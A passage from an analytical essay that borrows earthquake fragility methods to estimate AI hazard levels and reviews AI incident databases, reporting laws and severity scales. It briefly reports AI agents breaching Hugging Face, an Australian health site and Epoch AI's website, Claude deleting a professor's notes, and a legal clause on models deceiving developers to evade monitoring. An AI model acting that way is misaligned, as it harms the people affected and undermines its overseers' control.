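| 0.8 g | 10% | 98% | 22% | 72% | 50% |

For the weak building, multiplying each prior by the chance of damage gives 0.125, 0.215 and 0.098, which add up to 0.438. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 29%, 49% and 22%. If a strong building had the same damage, the probability of 0.8 g would be 50% instead of 22%.

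The prior has a large effect when there is only one building. If the surveyor had considered all three strengths equally likely, the damaged weak building would give them probabilities of 11%, 38% and 51%, making 0.8 g the most probable strength instead of 0.4 g. When seismologists know an earthquake's magnitude and location, they can get a prior from the way shaking weakens with distance, as in *Bayesian Estimations of Peak Ground Acceleration and 5% Damped Spectral Acceleration*. The right prior for a new AI system is less clear, since earlier systems may have been much less capable.

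### More buildings

More buildings provide more information, and the undamaged ones are often the most useful. The next table uses the original prior and assumes that, at a given strength, damage to each building is independent of damage to the others.

| Evidence | 0.2 g | 0.4 g | 0.8 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak building, damaged | 29% | 49% | 22% |
| One weak building damaged, one strong building undamaged | 38% | 53% | 9% |
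| Three weak buildings, all damaged | 3% | 53% | 44% |
| Ten weak buildings, seven damaged | 1% | 99% | under 1% |
| Ten weak buildings, all damaged | under 1% | 12% | 88% |

Three undamaged houses out of ten almost rule out 0.8 g, because at that strength only about one weak building in 40 escapes damage. If all ten houses were damaged, the evidence would set no upper limit on the shaking, and 1.6 g would fit slightly better than 0.8 g if the surveyor had also considered it. Tornado surveyors face the same saturation problem when a house has been swept off its foundation. Grünthal notes it too for villages made up entirely of class A houses, where intensities X, XI and XII look alike once most or all of the houses are in ruins.

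The 99% in the table is too high because damage to buildings on the same street is not independent. GEM divides β into three parts: differences between ground motions of the same nominal strength, differences between buildings of the same type, and uncertainty about where the damage state begins. Only the differences between buildings average out over ten houses. All ten went through nearly the same ground motion, and any error in the engineers' damage threshold affects every house.

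Suppose the shared part of β is 0.4 and the part specific to each house is 0.3. Independent sources of scatter combine by their squares, and √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so the curve for a single house stays the same. But if seven of ten houses were damaged, the probabilities would now be about 44% for 0.2 g, 53% for 0.4 g and 3% for 0.8 g. A hundred more houses on that street would hardly improve the estimate, whereas houses in another town might. Similarly, ten injuries among users of one medical app are weaker evidence about the underlying AI model than ten injuries from ten different apps, because they share one app's instructions and safeguards.

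### When nobody knows the type of building

If the surveyor considers the building equally likely to be weak or strong before seeing the damage, they can average the two chances of damage at each level of shaking and then apply Bayes' rule. The resulting probabilities are 23% for 0.2 g, 48% for 0.4 g and 29% for 0.8 g. These are closer to the probabilities for a weak building, because the damage raises the chance that the building is weak from 50% to about 75%.

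When old records don't make clear which type of house was damaged, Grünthal suggests assigning one intensity as if the houses were class A and another as if they were class B, then reporting the range. This is less precise than averaging, but the surveyor doesn't need to guess how common each type was.

A more serious problem arises if all the houses in a town are of one type and nobody knows which. A weak building at 0.4 g has the same 72% chance of damage as a strong one at 0.8 g, because the formula contains shaking strength and vulnerability only as the ratio x/θ. If 72% of the houses are damaged, both explanations fit equally well, and surveying a thousand more houses would not show which is right. Only outside information, such as the prior or a description of how people in that region built, could do so. Likewise, an AI system that breaks into 72% of the networks it attacks may be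 highly capable and facing good defences, or less capable and facing poor ones.

### What the inversion needs

The calculation depends on four conditions. The vulnerability of whatever was exposed to the hazard must be known, the damage curves must have been established beforehand, the hazard must not choose its targets, and all the damage must depend on a single measure of the hazard's strength.

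Engineers often lack vulnerability data even for earthquakes. *Spatial-variant causal Bayesian inference for rapid seismic ground failures and impacts estimation* (2024) notes that detailed data on building types are often unavailable across large disaster zones, which makes fragility curves difficult to use for rapid estimates. But surveyors can at least inspect the buildings afterwards. The equivalent for an AI incident would be to find out what the victim knew, which safeguards were on and who was checking the output.

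The curves have to come from evidence other than the damage under study, since that damage can reveal only the ratio x/θ. FEMA built its curves from tests of building components, experience of past earthquakes and expert judgement. Fitting a curve is difficult even when the shaking has been measured. *Reference prior for Bayesian estimation of seismic fragility curves* (Van Biesbroeck, Gauchy and colleagues, 2023) considers the common case in which engineers have few observations and know only whether each structure failed. If every failure in a small sample occurred at stronger shaking than every survival, the fitted curve can degenerate into a vertical step, with β at zero. An analyst who trusted such a curve would be far too certain about the strength of the hazard. The paper proposes a prior on θ and β that rules out the vertical step and gives more robust ranges of uncertainty.

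An earthquake shakes every building in a town, weak or strong, so the share of buildings damaged is evidence of how hard the ground shook. But people who use AI to attack others can pick the weakest targets, so the share of attacks that succeed depends partly on which targets they choose.

### One strength or several

Even for earthquakes, a single measure of strength is an approximation. Shaking combines fast and slow vibrations, and the slow ones usually do more damage to buildings. At rock sites near a fault in the western United States, a magnitude 8 earthquake produces about 4.5 times as much slow (one-second) motion as a magnitude 5 earthquake with the same peak acceleration, according to FEMA's figures. The value of θ in terms of peak acceleration therefore depends on the kind of earthquake, and FEMA provides a formula for adjusting it. Worden and colleagues also found that including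 magnitude and distance improved their predictions of intensity, which would not have happened if peak acceleration alone determined the effects.

AI raises larger complications than these. A system may be very good at hacking and poor at persuasion. Suppose criminals have used it to break into two well-defended companies, and many people have tried to run scams with it, but nobody has lost money to those scams. On a single scale of strength, the failed scams would lower the estimate, just as the undamaged strong building cut the probability of 0.8 g from 22% to 9%. But failed scams are weak evidence about hacking ability unless the two abilities are closely correlated across systems, which an analyst would have to establish separately.

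The fragility curve also assumes that more strength always means more damage. That is reasonable for hacking ability, but not for a propensity that can cause harm by being either too weak or too strong, such as a medical chatbot's readiness to answer.

One reply is to use a separate scale for each type of harm, and earthquake engineers do something similar. FEMA has one set of curves for damage from shaking and another for damage from ground that sinks or slides. The second set uses the distance the ground moves as the measure of strength. FEMA estimates the two kinds of damage separately and then combines the probabilities. Grünthal tells surveyors to leave out damage from landslides and liquefaction (soil that behaves like a liquid when shaken) when assigning an intensity. Similarly, an AI system could have separate hazard levels for break-ins, fraud and bad medical advice.

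This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it has costs.

Twenty incidents spread evenly over five scales leave four for each, and every scale needs its own curves and information about who or what was vulnerable. Some incidents also involve several abilities. An attacker might use an AI system to write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password, then use the same system to move through the company's network. A system with great skill at persuasion and modest skill at hacking could enable the same theft as a system with the reverse, so investigators can't infer either level from the theft alone. They could instead rate each step on its own scale if the company's records show which steps succeeded and which failed.

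Separate scales also leave capability and propensity mixed together. Suppose one AI agent attempts an unauthorised break-in on 1% of tasks and always succeeds, while another attempts one on 10% of tasks and succeeds a tenth of the time. Both break in on 1% of tasks, but against better defences the first agent would probably succeed more often than the second. Counting failed attempts as well as successful ones would distinguish the two agents.

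Tests can help decide how finely to divide the scales. If one number can describe hacking strength, AI systems should rank in the same order on every kind of network, given the same number of attempts and the same conditions. If one system gets into hospital networks more often than another but into bank networks less often, and chance doesn't explain either difference, hacking needs at least two scales.

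## What AI incident databases record

To infer an AI system's hazard level from the harm it causes, an analyst needs a description of each harmful event and some idea of how often the system did no harm. The obvious public sources are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository. All three can record an event only after someone has made it public.

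### Who collects incidents, and what counts as one

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a news story or other document, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system plays a part in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Editors apply a "but-for" test by considering whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

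The guide defines near harm narrowly. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, because something outside the system prevented an injury, but a robot that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on usually doesn't count either. These rules keep trivial errors out of the database, but they also exclude evidence about hazard level. In the invented example of a chatbot that advises on doses, 980 of the 1,000 dangerous answers a year did no harm, and most of those would not qualify as incidents even if every user reported them.

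The AIID gives each event one incident ID and files every source document about it as a report under that ID, so a second newspaper story or a later lawsuit doesn't create a new one. On 16 November 2026 the newest ID was 1828, though the number of separate incidents may be lower because editors retire duplicates. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new IDs from May to July 2026, ending at 1618, so editors added about 210 more in the following three and a half months. That pace partly reflects how fast the editors work, and one of the newest entries concerns a scam that began in 2022.

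According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor is automated. It uses Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI then summarises each event and explains why it is labelled an incident (actual harm) or a hazard (plausible future harm).

On 12 November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the AIID's highest ID. The difference is partly because the monitor counts items in which no particular AI system came close to hurting anyone. The hazards it listed that week included a German official's forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. The total is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous AI systems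 are.

The third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), also accepts submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares AIAAIC's definition of an incident with the others. AIAAIC counts sudden disruptions, losses, emergencies and crises that have caused or could have caused harm, but only once they are publicly known. An event that a company keeps secret is therefore not an incident under this definition. An analyst estimating the reporting rate would need a definition that doesn't depend on publicity.

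### Why an entry is not a unit of harm

AIID Incident 1824 is a romance scam in Taiwan in which prosecutors allege that a group used voice-changing AI to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). In Incident 1825, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall while avoiding an oncoming vehicle, and nobody was injured. Each incident has one entry, even though the alleged victims in the Taiwanese case number more than ten times the entries the AIID has ever issued.

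Some harms don't divide naturally into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm has no clear end because some families lost their children to foster care. An editor could treat the scandal as one incident or each family's experience as a separate one.

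Widely used systems can repeat the same failure many times. Paeth and colleagues point out that even a small chance of a false answer from a popular chatbot can affect thousands of people. The AI Incident Database calls a repeat a "variant" if it involves the same system and substantially similar causes and harms. Its editors may also keep one entry for a whole campaign, such as a disinformation operation, alongside separate entries for events within it, so adding up the entries would count some harm twice.

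An analyst therefore can't use the number of entries as the count of incidents in the equation that links recorded harm to dangerous behaviour. They would have to read the reports behind each entry and count the harmful events, where the reports allow it. The AIID's standard fields name the people or groups harmed but don't give their number. Extra classification schemes add detail for only some entries. When the database had more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues found that 214 had classifications under its main harm scheme. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify AIID reports.

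### What companies must report

Companies that develop or deploy AI systems have logs and usage figures that journalists lack. Reporting laws could reveal some of this information, but they apply to a small share of harmful events.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Yes |
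| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, except for deception |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | Yes, except for deception |

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An earlier version of New York's law set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopted California's definition.

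These triggers exclude some events that would reveal a lot about hazard level. In 2026, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

The wording of a trigger can also let companies avoid reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes US data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests its own eight AI reporting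 criteria against ten incidents and attributes systematic under-detection to how such criteria are designed.

New York's law applies only to models that take a great deal of money and computing power to train. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that such thresholds cannot account for agents, whose risk also depends on their autonomy, tools and deployment context. Incidents are also harder for a developer to see when it publishes a model's weights, because other people can then run the model on their own machines.

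The public will not see most of what companies report under these laws. Reports under Article 73 go to national regulators. California's law, as enacted in 2025, exempts incident reports from public-records requests and requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from 2027. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent agent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' own disclosures and the companies that the agents had breached.

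More governments are adding reporting requirements. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI regulator that will require rapid incident reporting.

### Reading one entry as an engineer would

On 9 November 2026 the OECD's monitor listed an incident in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a year's worth of lecture notes and a syllabus during a routine editing task. The files belonged to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and were later recovered. The case is minor, but the system clearly did something its user did not want, and the listing is fairly detailed by the monitor's standards.

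| What an engineer needs | What the listing gives | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "Claude", with no version | No |
| Tools and permissions | A mention of broad file access, and the label "human-in-the-loop" | Partly |
| Safeguards | Nothing about confirmation prompts or existing backups | No |
| Number of users | Nothing | No |
| Who was harmed, and how | Baude, who temporarily lost his notes and syllabus | Yes |
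| What would have happened without the AI | Nothing explicit | No |

Anthropic has released many versions of Claude, and without the version an analyst doesn't know which model's hazard level the incident bears on.

The "human-in-the-loop" label normally means that a person approves the system's actions, but it is unclear whether that happened here. Perhaps Baude approved the deletion without noticing what it was, in which case a safeguard existed and failed. Or perhaps Claude acted without asking and the AI-generated label is wrong, in which case there may have been no safeguard. A tornado surveyor similarly has to ask whether a house that blew away was ever bolted to its foundation.

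The missing number of users affects the estimate most. Claude would be a serious danger to people's files if it made one such deletion in a thousand editing tasks, but safer than most people are with their own files if it made one in a hundred million. The listing is consistent with either rate. Baude's session records could probably show the version, the permissions and whether Claude asked before deleting, but only Anthropic is likely to know how many similar tasks Claude completed without trouble.

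The last row is easy to guess for the professor's case. He would be unlikely to delete a year's worth of notes while editing them himself, so the loss probably wouldn't have happened without the AI. The Taiwanese romance scam is harder to judge. Prosecutors indicted 57 people, who had divided into teams to find victims and keep them paying, and some of the 20,000 victims might well have lost money without any voice-changing software.

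An entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) has standard fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, plus a description of about 500 characters. No field is specifically for permissions, safeguards or how much the system was used, although the attached reports may mention these details.

Even a well-designed form will have gaps if the person filling it in doesn't know the answers. AIID Incident 1828, for example, concerns AI agents that tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI during another company's safety tests. Epoch's report does not name the models because Epoch had not independently verified which ones were involved.

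### Proposals for better reports

Perset and colleagues set out 29 criteria in a common reporting framework for the OECD. They started from 88 candidates in four existing schemes, including the AIID and a portal for product recalls. They kept ten because at least three of the schemes already used them, and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven are mandatory: the title, the description, the system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A report could therefore meet every requirement without identifying the AI system's version.

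Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that requires reporters to state the AI system's version. It also lets reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and update them in follow-up reports.

| Information | OECD framework | Sidhu and colleagues' template |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Optional | Mandatory |
| Tools and permissions | Optional, level of autonomy only | Optional, covers autonomy and external tools |
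| Safeguards | Optional, as actions taken to prevent or limit harm | Optional |
| Number of users | Optional, in four broad levels of deployment | No field |
| Who was harmed | Optional | Mandatory |
| How many were harmed | Optional | Optional |
| What would have happened without the AI | No field, but a mandatory question about the system's causal role | No field, but a mandatory question about contributing factors |

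The template would have improved the entry about Baude's notes considerably, because it has fields for the version, tools and safeguards. An analyst could not get the exposure from either form. The OECD's highest level, "widespread deployment", covers any system in use across several sectors or countries. A system with a million conversations a year and one with a billion could both fall under this level, and an analyst who confused the two would be wrong about the rate of dangerous behaviour by a factor of a thousand. Sidhu and colleagues ask how many users the incident affected, not how much the system was used.

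It may be unreasonable to expect an incident report to include the number of conversations, since that number describes the system's use as a whole and a victim or journalist has no way to find it out. Developers could publish this number separately, broken down by version and type of task, and analysts could then combine it with the reports.

GovAI's recommendations mainly concern the law. It proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants regulators to specify what data developers must preserve, require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its source, and have independent investigators examine sufficiently serious cases. Near-miss reports would help most in estimating hazard levels, because they would record dangerous behaviour that happened to do no harm. Better tracing would address the problem Epoch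 had.

### Privacy, burden and confidentiality

The details an engineer wants are often in the user's conversation with the system, which may also contain medical or financial information. Companies can replace names with codes, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes still recover sensitive information. They acknowledge that collecting less data protects privacy but makes incidents harder to reconstruct. For many purposes, a company could keep the full log and report only the system's version, its permissions and the sequence of actions. That would have been enough for Baude's case, though a case of psychological manipulation would probably require the conversation itself.

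Broader reporting also means more reports to write and read. Wei and Heim cite one healthcare estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. At that ratio, a regulator that now receives 100 reports of harm a year could receive 30,000 more about near misses. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that confusing incident reporting with information sharing and incident response could produce systems too broad to act on. These concerns are a good argument against requiring a full investigation of every near miss, but a weaker one against brief, standardised reports that software can count, since an analyst estimating a rate needs the number of near misses more than the details of each.

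Companies also worry that reports will expose trade secrets or end up in court. Wei and Heim note that firms fearing litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, which would leave investigators with less evidence. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from use in lawsuits.

Aviation has dealt with this fear by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect voluntary reports and remove identifying details. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. US railways copied it, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as willing as airlines to take part, because developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information.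 GovAI proposes trial schemes that would give developers some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.

How much confidentiality hinders an analyst depends on what the reports leave out. To estimate a hazard level, an analyst rarely needs the name of the person who reported an incident but does need the name and version of the model. If California's annual summaries combine incidents from different developers without identifying the models, they may show how often serious incidents occur but won't help anyone estimate the hazard level of a particular system.

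## How AI severity scales grade harm

Incident reports are mostly prose, so severity scales make it easier to compare hundreds of them by grading how bad the harm was in each incident. The AI Incident Tracker grades incidents from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker has covered 1,600 of them. The tracker's categories of harm build on a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

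### Sorting harm by kind

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the CSET framework, in which an AI harm needs a person, place or thing that suffers it, an actual or potential harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. When a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check, so the crash was not an AI harm. A pedestrian's death in Arizona the following year does count, since the Uber car involved was driving itself and its software was poor at identifying people who crossed the road outside a crosswalk.

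The framework then divides harm into tangible and intangible. Other people can observe and verify tangible harm, such as a broken arm, a wrecked car or lost income. They usually can't directly observe intangible harm, such as psychological harm or a violation of someone's rights. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, an AI camera filming a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. This might have been only an inconvenience, or it might have caused the referee or the fans emotional distress.

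A second division separates harm that occurred (a "harm event") from harm that could reasonably have occurred (a "harm issue"). Suppose a self-driving car can't detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, which CSET treats as a type of harm issue. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue but not a near miss. The car is equally dangerous in all three cases, but a scale that grades only actual harm would rate the first as more severe than the others.

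Hoffmann and Frase left the severity of harm, and how widely it spreads, to future work.

### Five levels of severity

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version of the tracker, which added a severity scale with ten categories based on CSET's: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs), and child sexual exploitation and abuse, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. Each of the 13 categories has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

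MIT FutureTech gives detailed criteria for the original ten categories, in a version adapted for a survey of experts. Three of them show how the levels work.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
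| 3 Substantial | 1–99 deaths | $1 million–$100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

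The levels vary in width. Levels 2 to 4 for financial loss each span a factor of 100, while level 4 for physical harm runs from about 100 deaths to a million, a factor of 10,000. The financial criteria also have a gap, since a loss of $50 billion falls between levels 4 and 5. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* presents a shorter version of the scale that extends level 4 to $100 billion and rounds ambiguous cases down.

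Most of the intangible categories have few or no numbers. For differential treatment, level 2 covers "clear to systemic discrimination" and level 3 covers "widespread to institutionalized discrimination". A grader has to decide when systemic discrimination becomes widespread, and two careful graders could easily disagree.

### How a language model assigns the grades

In April 2025 the tracker sent each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model twice. In the first pass, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and classified the type of risk. In the second, it graded the severity of each harm from that structured list alone, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The tracker also stores a short justification for each decision and a confidence rating for the analysis. The company Arcola AI now runs the pipeline.

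Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity grade one or two points away from a human's, on an older scale from 0 to 10. The tracker switched to five levels in June 2025 (AI Incident Tracker, 2025), so the 20% figure can't be used as an error rate for the current scale.

A later pilot study by MIT used the five-level scale. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on ten incidents and graded each incident on ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of grades. Their agreement was only 0.31 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

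Reviewers can agree on most grades and still have a low kappa. Most incidents cause only a few types of harm, so most grades are probably 1, and agreeing on a grade that nearly always applies raises kappa very little. Suppose two reviewers grade 100 cases. Both give a 1 in 87 cases and a 2 in three, and in the other ten they differ, with each reviewer giving the 2 five times. They agree 90% of the time, but their kappa is only about 0.32. The minority of cases with real harm are the hard ones to grade, and the pilot contained too few of them to show how well people do it.

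Several language models matched or beat the human score of 0.31 without any change to their instructions, but the comparison favours the models. The pilot compared each model's grades with those the two reviewers settled on after discussion, whereas the human score compares the reviewers' first attempts with each other. If discussion removed some individual mistakes, a model as good as one reviewer should score above 0.31. Models also differ in how consistently they classify the same incident. Across all the pilot's classification tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 94% consistency over repeated runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 69%.

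People seem to agree more on narrower questions. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), human raters assessing incidents had an average kappa of 0.56 on a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles and 0.68 on one about chatbots. A language model agreed with the raters slightly more than they agreed with each other, but the comparison involved only a handful of raters.

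### Grading the Boeing 737 Max crashes

Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The crashes are Incident 3 in the AI Incident Database, and they show how a grader assigns a severity score to an event.

The grader first checks whether the crashes count as AI harm. The passengers and crew were harmed, and investigators linked both crashes to flight-control software that pushed the planes' noses down. Whether that software counts as AI depends on the definition, which CSET leaves to whoever uses the framework. If it does, the grader lists the types of harm, which Hoffmann and Frase identify as the deaths and the destruction of two aircraft.

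The 346 deaths put physical harm at level 4, since they exceed the level 3 limit of 99 and are far below a million. Property damage is at least level 3, because two airliners are worth far more than $1 million. It is level 4 if they were worth over $100 million together, which could depend on whether the grader uses the list price or what the airlines actually paid. A category with no reported harm is level 1.

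The tracker's own grades are similar. It rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately. An extract in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) lists Incident 3 with a 4 for direct physical harm, a 1 for direct malicious content and a 1 for inferred privacy harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers the highest rating in any category as a single-number summary of an incident, which here is 4, or "severe".

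That rating of 4 depends heavily on how many people were aboard. If the same fault had brought down two delivery flights with only two pilots on each, four people would have died and physical harm would have been rated 3, even though the software would have been just as dangerous.

### A version for forecasting

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) adapted the scale to grade harm that has not happened yet. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several anonymous rounds and see each other's reasoning in between. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 AI risks. For each risk, they divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely each level was over the next five years. If a risk could cause several types of harm, they were to use the highest level.

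Examples of harm at the top level are more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of global democratic collapse. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations and governments carried on as they were. These are forecasts of harm rather than estimates of hazard level.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equally bad. They suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also note that small changes to the criteria could move some risks across the 10% line. The scale has no category for harm to AI systems, so experts rating the risk to AI welfare had to adapt the human rights category, and several found this difficult.

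### Why grades can't be added or averaged

The levels are ordinal, so they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. Adding or averaging them can therefore mislead. Five incidents with minor injuries (level 1) add up to 5, the same total as one incident with over a million deaths (level 5). Suppose system A has had three incidents, all with severe injuries but no deaths (level 2), while system B has had two with minor injuries and one in which ten people died (level 3). System A averages 2 and system B about 1.7, so A appears more harmful even though only B's incidents killed anyone.

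| | Incidents | Average with levels numbered 1, 2, 3 | Average with levels numbered 1, 2, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| System B | 1, 1, 3 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

A looks worse with the first numbering and B with the second. Both numberings keep the levels in the right order, and the scale provides no basis for choosing between them. Some statistics don't depend on the numbering, such as the share of incidents that reached level 3 or higher, which is a third for B and zero for A.

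The Delphi study has the same problem when it reports average severity. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tied for the highest average, 3.49, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competition a 16.6% chance. Whether the two risks are equally severe depends on how much worse a 5 is than a 4.

Comparing grades between categories is harder still. If equal grades meant equally bad harm, the thresholds would imply a dollar value for a human life. Level 3 begins at one death or $1 million, and level 4 at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so each death would equal $1 million. Level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, so each death would equal $100,000, and there is no obvious reason to value a life less in a larger disaster.

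A leak of identifiable data on 1.1 million people gets a 4 for privacy, and a plane crash that kills 150 gets a 4 for physical harm. Few people would consider these equally bad, and Mylius explicitly does not claim that they are. He intended the levels to compare harms within each category. But a summary that uses an incident's highest rating in any category gives both incidents the same number.

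### AI Harmonics and Lorenz zonoids

Two related methods try to make use of the order of the grades without assuming distances between them. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, point out that annotators may reliably agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, yet disagree about how much worse. Their index, AIH, is the area under a curve. The horizontal axis is the cumulative share of incidents, starting with the least severe, and the vertical axis is the level reached, divided by the number of levels. If M levels have the numbers 1 to M, the area works out as:

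AIH = (average level − 0.5) ÷ M

AIH is therefore an average of the grades in another form, and it treats the levels as equally far apart. Vei and colleagues show that it is a linear function of an older index based on average rank. On a five-level scale, system A scores 0.30 and system B scores 0.23, so A again looks worse.

The researchers tested the method on 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. The annotations had no severity grades, so the researchers instead ranked nine groups of people and organisations, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. In this ranking, any harm to the general public counts as worse than any harm to workers, even if the workers died. Political and economic harm scored highest (0.85), and financial and business harm scored lowest (0.51). A few random swaps in the ranking hardly changed the order of the categories.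 But across all possible rankings, the score for political and economic harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86, so the result depends on a broad judgement about whose harm is worse.

Giudici and colleagues applied a second method to 1,498 incidents from the tracker. Economists use the Lorenz curve to show how unequally a population shares its income, and this method extends the curve to several quantities at once. In their numerical example, five observations have the values (1, 4), (2, 3), (4, 5), (5, 8) and (7, 9). The first two make up 2/5 of the observations, 3/19 of the first total and 7/29 of the second, and these three fractions are the coordinates of one point. Repeating this for every possible subset produces 32 points, including the origin, and the smallest convex shape that contains them all is the Lorenz zonoid. If all five observations were identical, the shape would be a line. Gini indices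 summarise the inequality in a single number.

In the AI data, the observations are the five severity levels, and the quantities are the numbers of direct, indirect and inferred harms at each level. The indices therefore measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the levels, regardless of which levels have the most incidents. An invented example illustrates this with ten incidents in each category, all causing only direct harm.

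| Category | Incidents at levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | AIH | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly negligible | 9, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Evenly spread | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mostly catastrophic | 0, 0, 0, 1, 9 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The Gini index is the same for the mildest category and the worst. In the tracker's data, environmental harm came first on both main indices, probably because almost every incident has a grade of 1 for it. In an earlier version of the tracker, only one incident had a grade above 1 for direct environmental damage, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*. One of the two indices ranks the ten categories in exactly the reverse order of their AIH scores for direct harm.

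Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not in itself indicate greater severity, but they also suggest that categories with high values may deserve closer attention. The warning is the better guide because neither method includes a judgement about how bad each kind of harm is, so a 4 for privacy is not comparable with a 4 for physical harm.

### What the tornado scale has that these scales lack

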